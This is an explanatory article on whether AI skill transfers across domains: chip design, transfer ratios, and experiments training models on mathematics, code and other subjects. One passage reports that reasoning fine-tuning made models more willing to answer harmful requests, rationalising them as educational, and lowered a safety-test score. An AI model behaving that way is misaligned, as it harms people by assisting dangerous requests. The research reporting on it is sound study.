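# Whether AI capability transfers across domains, from reasoning and code to chip design and science

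## What it means for a capability to transfer

In artificial intelligence, transfer means that ability at one kind of task carries over to another. The question rarely came up for older programs that did a single job, such as playing chess. It matters for large language models, which learn to produce text by predicting it, because one model can write essays, solve equations and repair software, while its developer may be working to improve only a few of those abilities at a time. Improving some abilities may improve the others, leave them unchanged or make them worse. People who expect a model that excels at programming to excel next at drug discovery are assuming that its gains will transfer.

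Chip design shows why it is hard to tell whether a capability has transferred. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in its own Jalapeño chip and in designs by the chipmaker AMD. The models did this by rewriting register-transfer-level code (RTL), which describes how a digital circuit stores and moves data. RTL resembles software. Engineers usually write it in Verilog or SystemVerilog, languages with variables, conditions and reusable modules, so a model that is good at software could plausibly have applied that skill to RTL. But OpenAI may also have trained the model on circuits, in which case direct training could explain its success. Both explanations could be partly right. Telling them apart requires definitions, a measure of transfer and an experiment that only the developer can run on a commercial model.

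### Skills, methods and resources

Here, a *domain* is a class of tasks that share subject matter, data and a way of judging success. Competition mathematics is one domain, and circuit design is another. In circuit design, the problems concern timing and silicon area, the data is hardware code, and a good design behaves correctly and does well on power, performance and area (PPA, the three quantities that chip designers trade off).

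The boundaries between domains are partly a matter of choice. A good Python programmer's ability to write Verilog counts as transfer only if the two languages are treated as separate domains rather than grouped together as "code". *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether training gains reach new domains, groups medicine, law and finance as knowledge-intensive reasoning. Practitioners might find that grouping odd, but the study also measures the subfields separately, which helps. A claim about transfer means little unless its author has defined the domains, preferably before seeing the results.

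*Skill transfer* is a change in a trained model's performance in one domain caused by training it in another. A model that is good at both mathematics and law doesn't necessarily show transfer, because its developer may have trained it in both. The change can be negative. For example, a model trained heavily in mathematics may get worse at following ordinary instructions.

*Method transfer* is the reuse of a training or search technique in a new domain, usually with new data and a newly trained model, without carrying over the skill learned in the old domain. Hu and colleagues' work contains both kinds of transfer. They trained three models by running one algorithm separately on mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive questions. It is method transfer if the algorithm works on all three sets of data, and skill transfer if the model trained on mathematics then does better on legal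 questions. A technique could work in every field where it is tried, even if each resulting model is useless outside the field it was trained in.

Another kind of transfer, here called *resource transfer*, has less to do with what a model learns. It occurs when people, know-how and computing power move from AI developers into other industries. OpenAI attributed the rapid development of its Jalapeño chip to its own engineering teams and models and to the silicon expertise of its partner Broadcom, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Jalapeño is the first AI chip from OpenAI and Broadcom*. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, repeatedly stressed the importance of talented engineers in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* (2026). One of those engineers, Clive Chan, left in June for the hardware team at Anthropic, a rival AI developer, and took his experience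 of the project with him. That move stayed within the AI industry, but an engineer could also leave for a drug company or a carmaker.

An AI developer might therefore succeed in a new industry because it hires well and owns many processors, even if its models contribute little. From outside, this would look much like success that came from a model's transferable skill, but the consequences would differ. A developer can sell a model with such a skill to every firm in an industry at once, while an experienced team works in one place at a time.

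### How a model acquires a skill

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of training. The model processes a large body of text or other data and repeatedly predicts the next token, a piece of text that is typically a few characters long. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and something about almost any subject people write about often enough, including fields the developer didn't specifically consider.

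*Supervised fine-tuning* comes later and covers a narrower range of material. The model imitates worked examples written by people or generated by a stronger model. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) had a large model write solutions to mathematics problems, threw away those that ended in a wrong answer and trained a smaller model to reproduce the rest.

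In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Huan and colleagues also used their mathematics problems for reinforcement learning on a second copy of the small model. This copy got no example solutions to copy from, and its reward depended only on whether its final answer was right.

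The score often comes from a *verifier*, an automatic check that needs no human judgement. In mathematics, the verifier can compare the final answer with the known one, and in software it can run the program against a set of tests, but no comparable program can check whether a legal opinion is sound. Circuit design does have verifiers, because engineers already use electronic design automation (EDA) software to simulate, check and lay out chips. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Models Boost AMD Chip Design Efficiency by 14 Percent Gains*, a report from the news agency ANI, describes OpenAI's models using tools from the EDA company Synopsys to confirm that a rewritten circuit still behaved like the original and to estimate the effect on its PPA.

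Verifiers make transfer harder to detect. If a field has a verifier that is easy to run, a developer can train a model directly on that field's tasks. Mathematics, software and circuit design all have such verifiers, so strong results there are weak evidence that capability transferred from another field. A strong result in a field with no verifier and little written material would be better evidence of transfer.

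### A ratio for transfer, and how it misleads

A simple measure of skill transfer divides the relative gain in the target domain by the relative gain in the domain of training:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{(\text{target score after} - \text{before}) \,/\, \text{before}}{(\text{trained-domain score after} - \text{before}) \,/\, \text{before}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team trains a model on mathematics alone and its score on a mathematics test goes from 40 to 60. That is a relative gain of 20/40, or 50 per cent. Before the training, the model scored 20 on a test of circuit design. Its score afterwards might come out in any of these ways:

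| Circuit-design score | Relative gain | Transfer ratio | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 → 25 | +25% | +0.5 | positive |
| 20 → 20 | 0% | 0 | zero |
| 20 → 15 | −25% | −0.5 | negative |

A ratio of +0.5 means that the relative gain in circuit design was half the relative gain in mathematics. Huan and colleagues call this ratio the Transferability Index. They average the relative gains when a domain has several tests, and they multiply the ratio by 100.

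Their results also show how misleading the ratio can be. One model that they fine-tuned on mathematics had an index of +741.5 for other kinds of reasoning, which suggests that the training helped seven times as much outside mathematics as within it. But the model had improved at mathematics by an average of only about 18 per cent, so the division was by a small number. And on a planning test, one of the four tests of other reasoning, its score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a relative gain of nearly 550 per cent because the starting score was so low. (A model fresh from pretraining may do badly on a test because it doesn't answer in the expected form, and then almost any fine-tuning will help.) The model improved on one of the remaining three tests and got worse on the other two. Without the planning test, the same figures give an index of about −25.

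Another model from the experiment had an index of only +79.6, but it did better on three of those four tests and far better at mathematics.

The ratio is undefined when the score in the trained domain stays the same, and it is positive when a model gets worse at everything. Hu and colleagues avoid the division by reporting the change in accuracy in percentage points. They pool the questions from all the tests in a domain, so that large tests count more than small ones, and check whether the change is larger than chance would explain. Their measure is steadier, but it treats a rise from 10 to 20 per cent the same as a rise from 70 to 80, which is not obviously right because the last points on a hard test may be much harder to gain. The ratio is a useful summary as long as the raw scores are reported with it.

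### Three hard cases

Suppose a model was exposed to circuit design in pretraining, through Verilog code, lecture notes and engineering forums on the public web. A team then trains the model further on software alone, and its circuit-design score rises. This is skill transfer because the software training caused the rise, which the team can confirm by comparing the model before and after. But the team can't conclude that the model learned circuit design from software. The model may already have had the relevant knowledge, and the new training may have taught it to use that knowledge, for instance by working in steps and checking each one. The distinction matters for predicting transfer to other fields, because training elsewhere may help in a field with a large public literature but not in one whose knowledge is in company files and technicians' hands-on skills.

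Next, suppose an algorithm learns a board game and later, starting from scratch, learns to arrange components on a chip. This is only method transfer, because the system that handles the chip retains nothing learned from the game. The case is less clear if the engineers keep the trained model and continue training it on chip data. They then need to compare it with a fresh model that has the same architecture and is trained on the same chip data. If the game-trained model learns faster or ends up better, the difference is skill transfer. If it doesn't, only the method has transferred.

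The remaining case is a general model with a specialist tool. A language model's circuit designs may improve once it can use a circuit simulator, even without further training. That improvement comes from the model and the simulator together, and it doesn't count as skill transfer because skill transfer requires training. But knowing when to run a simulator and how to respond to its error messages is a skill, and a model might have learned it from examples of programmers dealing with compiler errors. A researcher could test this by giving the same model the same simulator before and after training it on software.

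Firms now use many such combinations in chip design. Ho told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI relied on the standard EDA tools for the final checks before manufacture, and that "There's no real alternative today." The combination will soon become closer. In September 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and a joint model, GPT-Synopsys, which the companies are training to use EDA tools as expert designers do, according to Asianet Newsable. However well that model performs, its results will be evidence about training in chip design and very little evidence about what software skill can do alone.

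### Why it takes a controlled experiment

Each of these cases depends on comparing a model that has had some piece of training with the same model without it. Finished models rarely allow such a comparison. Hu and colleagues tried it with 18 publicly downloadable models, comparing each with the base model it was trained from. Many of the developers had mixed domains in their training data, and they had used different algorithms and settings. If a model trained on mathematics and code improves at law, the cause could be the mathematics, the code or some detail of the training method.

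The team also trained three copies of one small model, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-intensive reasoning, with 40,000 problems each. They kept the algorithm and settings the same, removed any overlap between the training problems and the tests, and gave every copy the same 16 tests. Any difference between the copies that is too large to be chance must therefore come from the training data. This is the only design that isolates skill transfer, because no other design changes the training domain and nothing else.

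Even so, the experiment measures only the effect of additional training. It can't show where the model's abilities first came from, because the starting model had already learned from the output of DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, and had surely seen mathematics, code and much else. The model was also tiny by commercial standards, with about 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

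Outsiders can't do even this much with a commercial model, because they get only the finished model's answers. They would need a copy of the model from before the training in question, and the training data sorted by domain, to leave one domain out and train again.

Public disclosure doesn't fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest range on the form, and lists source code, technical documentation and patent repositories among the contents. It gives no amounts by domain and doesn't mention circuit code. That omission is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on any, since "source code" could easily include Verilog. OpenAI also lists data that experienced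 professionals helped to create, and synthetic data for domains where specialised material is scarce, a description that would fit circuit design well. The company may also train on people's sessions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its programming tool, subject to their privacy settings, and some of those people presumably design chips.

It isn't clear whether the models behind the chip work were the ones OpenAI sells. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that there is "no word" on whether the researchers used unmodified versions.

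Outsiders can instead write new test problems after a model's data cut-off, which rules out memorised answers but not long practice on similar problems. They can also experiment on open models to learn how training in one domain can affect performance in another, though not how it affected Astra. The cheapest way for OpenAI to run the missing experiment would be to take a pretrained model and repeat the later stages of training without any circuit material. Also removing whatever the model had read about circuits in pretraining would require pretraining another model from scratch. Without some such test, nobody outside the company can say how much of the models' skill with circuits came from training on software and how much from training on circuits. It seems most likely that both contributed, but this is a guess.

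## Whether training in one reasoning domain improves others

Since 2025, several teams have measured skill transfer by training open models further in one domain, usually mathematics, and testing them in others.

In most of these experiments, training on mathematics also made models better at programming. The results for law, medicine, logic puzzles and everyday instructions conflict, and many models lost abilities. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how long teams trained their models, which models they started with and how they scored those models before training.

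### Training on mathematics alone

Huan and colleagues began by surveying more than 20 open models that did well at mathematics. They sorted their tests into mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medical exams) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a passage. They report that most of the models failed to transfer their mathematical gains, a stronger claim than their figures for other reasoning support. They list transfer ratios for nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning (imitation) and six trained by reinforcement learning. Eight of the nine fine-tuned models improved at other reasoning, but all nine got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning. All six models trained by reinforcement learning improved at other reasoning, and five of them also improved at the tasks that need little reasoning.

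These models differed in more than their training method, so the team then ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter Alibaba model that had only been pretrained, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate solutions written by a larger Qwen model, going through them one and a half times. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each problem.

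Both copies became far better at mathematics. On AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, the starting model scored 13.0 per cent, the imitation copy 52.0 and the reinforcement copy 55.7. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the reinforcement copy rose from 29.7 to 40.6 and the imitation copy fell to 21.9. The largest gap was on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise false statements. The reinforcement copy went from 35.7 to 40.7 there, and the imitation copy dropped to 2.3. (The paper prints the reinforcement copy's average for other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores behind it average about 51.)

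### Why imitation may make a model forget more

Researchers call a loss of earlier abilities *forgetting*, or *catastrophic forgetting* when it is severe. Huan and colleagues attribute it to how far each kind of training moves a model from its starting point.

Reinforcement learning reinforces only attempts that the model could already write, while imitation raises the probability of another model's phrases, including some that the learner would hardly ever have chosen. Imitation does this for every token of a long solution, including those irrelevant to getting the answer right. The model can then carry these new habits into contexts where they don't belong.

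One of the team's examples is a request for a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The team checked where the starting model would have ranked every token in each model's reply. In the reinforcement copy's reply, 14 tokens had changed rank, compared with 158 in the imitation copy's. Many of those 158 were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which suit a long mathematical solution but not a resignation email.

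They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probability to every possible next token and grows as their predictions differ more. On an instruction-following test, it was 0.019 for the copy trained with reinforcement learning and 0.283 for a copy trained to imitate shorter solutions that left out the long deliberation.

Another of their measurements fits the explanation less well. They reduced the activity inside each model to the two directions in which it varied most, and measured how far its centre moved during training. On tasks that need little reasoning, the centre moved almost as far in the reinforcement copy (36.9 units) as in the copy that imitated long solutions (38.2), although the first averaged 53.2 per cent on those tasks and the second 21.1. In the copy that imitated shorter solutions, the centre moved about three times as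 far, 113.7 units, but that copy forgot less than the one that imitated long solutions, averaging 29.0 per cent.

In the version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Huan and colleagues put less weight on reinforcement learning itself. They now identify *on-policy* training, in which a model learns from text it produced itself, as the main cause of transfer, whether the training signal comes from rewards or supervised learning. This correction is useful because the original experiment changed the source of the text and the training signal at the same time.

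### The experiment repeated

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the experiment with the same starting model and collection of mathematics problems. It again found a gain in programming, but its reinforcement copy also lost some earlier abilities. The table gives both teams' scores in per cent. Each cell lists the scores for the starting model, the imitation copy and the reinforcement copy, in that order.

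| Test | Huan and colleagues | Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 / 52.0 / 55.7 | 14.3 / 63.0 / 33.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 / 21.9 / 40.6 | 29.4 / 18.8 / 35.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 / 55.9 / 57.7 | 42.4 / 56.1 / 47.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 / 68.6 / 65.4 | 54.3 / 61.8 / 66.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 / 42.3 / 70.0 | 66.2 / 22.0 / 59.6 |
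| HaluEval (recognising falsehoods) | 35.7 / 2.3 / 40.7 | 35.8 / 0.0 / 29.1 |

The planning scores show why gains reported in all such experiments need to be read with caution. After reinforcement learning, the two teams' copies of the model scored 65.4 and 66.1. But one team reported a gain of 55 points and the other a gain of 12, because they started from different scores for the untrained model.

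Imitation's score of exactly zero on HaluEval probably means that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in the model's output, since even a model that guessed would be right some of the time. That still makes the model less useful, but it isn't the same as losing knowledge. Imitation also made the model much better at math than reinforcement learning did in this experiment, so reinforcement learning may have disturbed the model less partly because the model learned less.

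Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that could already follow instructions, on the mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning barely changed its scores in mathematics (from 25.9 to 28.4 on AIME 2024) or on LiveCodeBench (from 30.5 to 30.8). Its score fell from 24.4 to 21.0 on CodeContests, another programming test, and rose from 43.3 to 52.6 on a test of using software tools. The Qwen model, by contrast, had improved on CodeContests and got worse at using tools. Imitation made Gemma worse at everything tested outside mathematics. The worked solutions it imitated came from a Qwen model, and the team suggests that they suited a smaller Qwen better than they suited Gemma. That fits the idea that a model forgets more when the text it imitates differs more from its own.

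### Longer training changes the result for imitation

A simpler explanation for imitation's poor results is that the teams may have stopped training too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 solved mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, they found large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere, as Huan and colleagues had. When they kept training for eight passes, scores in several other domains dipped, recovered and ended above where they had started. LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5 to 55.1, GPQA-Diamond from 44.1 to 63.3 and IFEval from 64.2 to 68.9.

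Answer length followed a matching curve. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers that explored unproductive paths, as if it had learned the form of careful reasoning before learning how to use it. Later its answers became shorter and more accurate. With the number of training steps held fixed, repeating problems helped more than adding new ones. A model trained for eight passes over 2,500 problems scored 59.9 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8 for one pass over 20,000.

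Ren and colleagues' results are a serious problem for the on-policy explanation, because the model transferred well even though it was imitating another model's text throughout training. Both the teacher and the student were Qwen models, but the result was similar when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions. On-policy training may still be the safer choice for a short run, but the results contradict the stronger claim that imitation produces only narrow specialists.

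The quality of the solutions also mattered. When the team used solutions from NuminaMath, an existing collection they treat as lower in quality, the LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5 to 20.4, and even the score on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, fell. Training also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests, and longer training didn't remove this effect. Their written reasoning sometimes included the justification that the purpose was educational. Similarly, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered their Qwen model's score on WildGuardTest, a safety test, from 74.0 to 66.3.

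Ren and colleagues trained another copy of the model on 20,000 programming examples, so transfer can be compared in both directions. A fair standard is the gain from training directly on the target domain. On AIME 2024, programming examples raised the model's score from 14.7 to 60.3 and mathematics examples raised it to 66.0, so programming produced about 89 per cent of the direct gain. On LiveCodeBench, mathematics examples raised the score from 37.5 to 55.1 and programming examples raised it to 66.9, so mathematics produced about 60 per cent of the direct gain. These percentages are rough because the examples came from different collections, but the transfer from programming to mathematics was still large for a model trained on no mathematics in that stage.

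### Law, finance and medicine

Mathematics and programming both rely on reasoning in exact steps, which Hu and colleagues call structured reasoning. They tested whether training models on such reasoning also improves their performance in subjects where a good answer depends on interpreting documents and weighing incomplete evidence.

The 18 downloaded models gained an average of 2.9 percentage points in the domains used for their reinforcement training and lost an average of 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied so widely that these averages describe hardly any of the individual models. Outside the training domains, one model lost 28 points and another gained 24. Of the five models trained on programming alone, two improved at programming by 25 and 30 points, one improved by about 5, and two got worse.

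The team's own three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model give cleaner evidence. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points over all the other tests together. It improved at programming, so the loss came from law, finance and medicine. The programming copy also got worse at those subjects, and its effect on mathematics was weaker and less consistent than the mathematics copy's effect on programming. (Ren and colleagues' figures point the other way, so it is too early to name the better training domain.)

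The copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved at mathematics, stayed the same at programming and got worse at knowledge-intensive questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning contains the ingredients of structured reasoning. That might be right, but this training run is weak evidence for it, because it harmed the domain it was meant to improve. The extra practice may instead have helped a small model finish its answers properly, which would help most in mathematics.

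Some of the scores raise doubts about the tests. In a comparison of a finance model with the model it came from, accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical test, fell from 3.3 to 1.3 per cent. The possible answers are yes, no and maybe, so guessing should get about a third of them right. Both models were evidently failing to answer in a form that the scoring program accepted, so the drop is little evidence of a change in medical knowledge.

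The team repeated the mathematics training with another reinforcement learning algorithm and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The Llama model showed modest transfer, with a statistically significant gain of 1.4 points outside mathematics, compared with 6.5 points within it. The team nevertheless presents both repeats as confirmation that transfer is weak.

There is direct evidence that training on mathematics can improve performance in medicine. *X-Reasoner* (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics questions and found that it improved significantly on medical questions, including some with images. A copy trained by imitation on general text did slightly better overall, but the two methods used different data, so the comparison can't show which method is better. Multiple-choice medical questions may be more like mathematics than they look, because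 a model can work through the options and eliminate them. None of these experiments found a gain in interpreting contracts, which is a different kind of task.

Less forgetting is also easy to mistake for transfer. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a model's other skills better than imitation did, but produced limited gains outside mathematics. Such training would suit a developer who wants to improve a model's mathematics without damaging its other skills, but not one who hopes it will also improve the model's legal work.

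### Whether pretraining explains the difference

If training on mathematics mainly brings out what a model already knows about other subjects, it should help more in subjects that the pretraining data covered well.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built GURU, a collection of 92,000 training problems, to study questions like this. It covers six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (predicting a short program's output or input) and questions about tables. They took 3,000 problems from each domain and used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on each set separately.

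The models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains, but they improved meaningfully at logic, simulation and table tasks only when trained on those directly. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes. The team argues that mathematics, programming and science are common in pretraining data and the other three are rare, so training in an unfamiliar domain is more likely to build a new skill.

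The results fit that account but don't test it, because the team didn't vary the pretraining. A proper test would involve pretraining two models, one with many logic puzzles and one with none, and then giving both the same training in mathematics. Without that test, it remains possible that the three "rare" domains show little transfer because their answers take unusual forms, or because their problems have little in common with the rest of the collection. The team tried to reduce the effect of unusual answer forms by training each copy until its scores levelled off. They also chose the version of each copy with the best average over 13 tests, which may slightly overstate transfer because those tests cover all the domains.

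Simulation is hard to reconcile with the explanation. Its problems consist of ordinary Python code, which is abundant in any model's training data, but that data rarely shows someone tracing a program by hand and writing down the result. Exposure would therefore have to mean exposure to a kind of task, which is hard to measure independently of how well the model performs. Medicine and law are also hard to reconcile with it, because the web is full of both, yet Hu and colleagues found no gain in either after training on mathematics or programming.

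Other evidence is mixed. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) supports the GURU result for logic. It found that after reinforcement learning on mathematics, larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues. But it also found only marginal gains in programming and science, where transfer should have been easy. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that training on mathematics alone raised their model's success rate on BoxNet, a puzzle it could hardly do before, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent. Familiarity with a domain probably helps transfer, but it can't be a strict requirement.

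### Strategies that help and strategies that get in the way

The BoxNet result comes from a study of how reinforcement learning changes a model's choice of strategy. Cheng, Huang and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, and used a language model to sort the answers by strategy. Exhaustive search and algebraic simplification, for example, count as different strategies for the same problem. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the starting model's 16 answers to that question. On one programming question, all 16 of the starting model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is faster.

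The team built a mathematical model in which an AI first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Let $M$ be the set of strategies that would solve a new problem, and let $S$ be the set that earlier training most strongly favours for problems like it. If $\pi_0$ gives the starting model's probabilities, then after very long training the chance of picking a strategy that works is

$$P_{\text{after}} = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

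Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model facing a new problem tries algebra on 50 per cent of its attempts, search on 30 per cent and recalling a similar case on 20 per cent. Training on mathematics then eliminates recall and leaves the ratio of algebra to search unchanged, so the model tries search on 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent, of its attempts. If only search can solve the problem, the model is now more likely to solve it, and skill has transferred. If only recall can solve it, the model now fails every time and has forgotten. The training produces both results by changing how often the model uses strategies it already had, without adding a new one.

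This describes an extreme that real training doesn't reach, and the proof assumes that the model's representations of the training problems have nothing in common with one another. The formula is also more useful for explaining results than for predicting them, since nobody can list $S$ and $M$ for a legal question in advance. But it does show why there is no single answer to whether mathematics training transfers. For example, a model that learns to search exhaustively will be better at some planning problems and worse at problems that call for recalling a precedent.

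It also helps show whether transfer adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. The team gave the models 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On AIME 2024, training on mathematics more than doubled the success rate for single attempts but lowered the share of problems solved at least once from 90 to 83 per cent. The model became more reliable but could solve slightly fewer of the problems. On BoxNet, a domain where the model had no training at that stage, the share solved at least once rose from 34 to 51 per cent, so the model could solve problems it had not solved before.

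Ren and colleagues have the most striking evidence that strategies can transfer with very little subject matter. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's score rose from 44.1 to 53.0 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and from 37.5 to 43.8 on LiveCodeBench. Countdown involves only arithmetic, but the solutions contained a lot of trying, checking and backtracking, and the researchers think the model picked up those habits. Its score for following instructions fell from 64.2 to 61.3.

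### From using tools to writing software

All of this concerns questions with short answers or single programs. Developers increasingly use models as *agents*, which work through a long task by calling software tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Skill at this plausibly carries over between kinds of work, because recovering from a failed step is much the same whether the tool is a calendar or a compiler.

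*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a model trained on a collection of tool-use tasks that includes no software engineering. After training, the model's score rose from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and from 44.9 to 47.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work. It also improved on most parts of an outside test of tool use but did slightly worse on others.

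This is closer to commercial practice than a mathematics quiz, and a rise of almost 6 points on SWE-Bench Pro would be useful. But the researchers ran the full experiment only once and couldn't calculate confidence intervals for all their results. The rise of 2.8 points in particular could easily be due to chance. The description "no software engineering" also applies only to this stage of training. The model could already solve a fifth of the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, so it must have learned to program earlier. The new training may have taught it to keep working until it finished a task.

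### Why the results disagree

The table lists the main results by source and target domain. "RL" means reinforcement learning, and paired figures are scores in per cent before and after training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Method and starting model | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Programming | RL, Qwen3-14B | 29.7 → 40.6 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Programming | Imitation, 1.5 passes, Qwen3-14B | 29.7 → 21.9 | Huan and colleagues |
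| Mathematics | Programming | Imitation, 8 passes, Qwen3-14B | 37.5 → 55.1 | Ren and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Programming | RL, Gemma-3-12B | 30.5 → 30.8 | Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
| Programming | Mathematics | Imitation, 8 passes, Qwen3-14B | 14.7 → 60.3 | Ren and colleagues |
| Mathematics or programming | Law, finance, medicine | RL, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Worse | Hu and colleagues |
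| Law, finance, medicine and other subjects | Mathematics | RL, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Better | Hu and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Medicine | RL | Better | *X-Reasoner* |
| Any other GURU domain | Logic, simulation, tables | RL, Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion) | No meaningful gain | Cheng, Hao and colleagues |
| Tool use | Software engineering | Further training of an agent | 20.5 → 26.3 | *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* |

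The starting model accounts for a good part of the disagreement. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pretrained, so almost any training in careful reasoning could improve it at almost anything. Hu and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason at length from a stronger model's answers. It had made that general improvement before the experiment began, so what it still had to learn from mathematics may have been mostly mathematics. Gemma had also been trained further after pretraining, and it gained little.

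Differences in scoring account for more of the disagreement. Three teams tested the same Qwen3-14B-Base model on MATH500 before any further training and got 60.4, 75.5 and 77.8. These gaps come from prompts, settings and rules for recognising an answer, and they are larger than many of the transfer effects in dispute. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) illustrates the problem with a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical claims. The model's MATH500 score rose from 13 to 55 per cent after imitation training, and the researchers attribute part of that gain to its having learned to present answers in the expected form. Later reinforcement learning raised the score to 65 per cent, and they regard that smaller gain as the transfer.

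The teams also mean different things by an unseen domain. Hu and colleagues count programming as unseen if the last stage of training contained only mathematics, so their average for unseen domains combines a gain in programming with a loss in law. Huan and colleagues put programming, science, planning and medicine into one group, where a big gain in planning can hide a loss in medicine. Cheng, Hao and colleagues treat writing a program and predicting its output as separate domains, though many people would call them one. None of these teams removed a subject from pretraining, so in every experiment "unseen" means that the model hadn't been trained on the subject recently.

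### How far the results apply to commercial models

The models in these controlled experiments mostly had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and the teams trained them on a few thousand to about 50,000 problems. It is unclear whether the results apply to much larger commercial models, because the evidence on how transfer changes with model size is mixed.

Ren and colleagues found that transfer was greater in stronger models. Eight passes through the same mathematics examples raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, by 17.6 points and the 8-billion one's by 1.9. Huan and colleagues' survey included a family of imitation models, S1.1, in which the 7-billion-parameter model got worse at other reasoning and the 32-billion one got better. The larger model also lost less of its earlier ability. Hu and colleagues found instead that gains in the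 trained domain grew faster with model size than gains elsewhere. The GURU experiments showed about the same pattern of transfer at both model sizes tested. Extrapolating from any of these results to a model many times larger would be a guess.

Commercial training also differs in kind, because a developer has no reason to spend its last stage of training on mathematics alone when it can mix in every domain for which it has a verifier. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried a small version of this by adding 5,000 programming problems to their 48,000 in mathematics. The resulting Qwen model did better than the mathematics-only copy at both programming (30.2 against 23.6 on CodeContests) and mathematics (46.2 against 33.1 on AIME 2024), but it was slightly worse at following instructions.

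The severe forgetting in some of these experiments is therefore unlikely to appear in a finished product, because a developer would notice it and train the model further to repair it. It is harder to predict whether the gains would appear there. Transfer between the closely related domains of mathematics and programming has appeared with several methods and starting models, and it is unlikely to vanish entirely at larger scale. The small models' results are least consistent for subjects without reliable verifiers, where a developer would need transfer most.

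## Why scores in different fields rise together

AI models that score well in one field tend to score well in others. Outsiders can see this pattern by comparing commercial models' scores, but they can't retrain those models to find out how training in mathematics affected their other skills. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. For benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, it was 0.68, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category.

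Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and Epoch AI warns that this alone raises the correlations between benchmarks when the models span a wide range of release dates. Scores that rise together therefore do not by themselves show broad transfer between fields.

### Extracting a common factor

*Principal component analysis* reduces a table of scores to a few weighted sums. The first sum captures as much of the variation between models as any single number can. In this invented example, four models take three tests, and the last two columns come from the analysis.

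| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | −41 | −14 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 20 | −29 | +14 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 60 | +29 | +14 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 80 | +41 | −14 |

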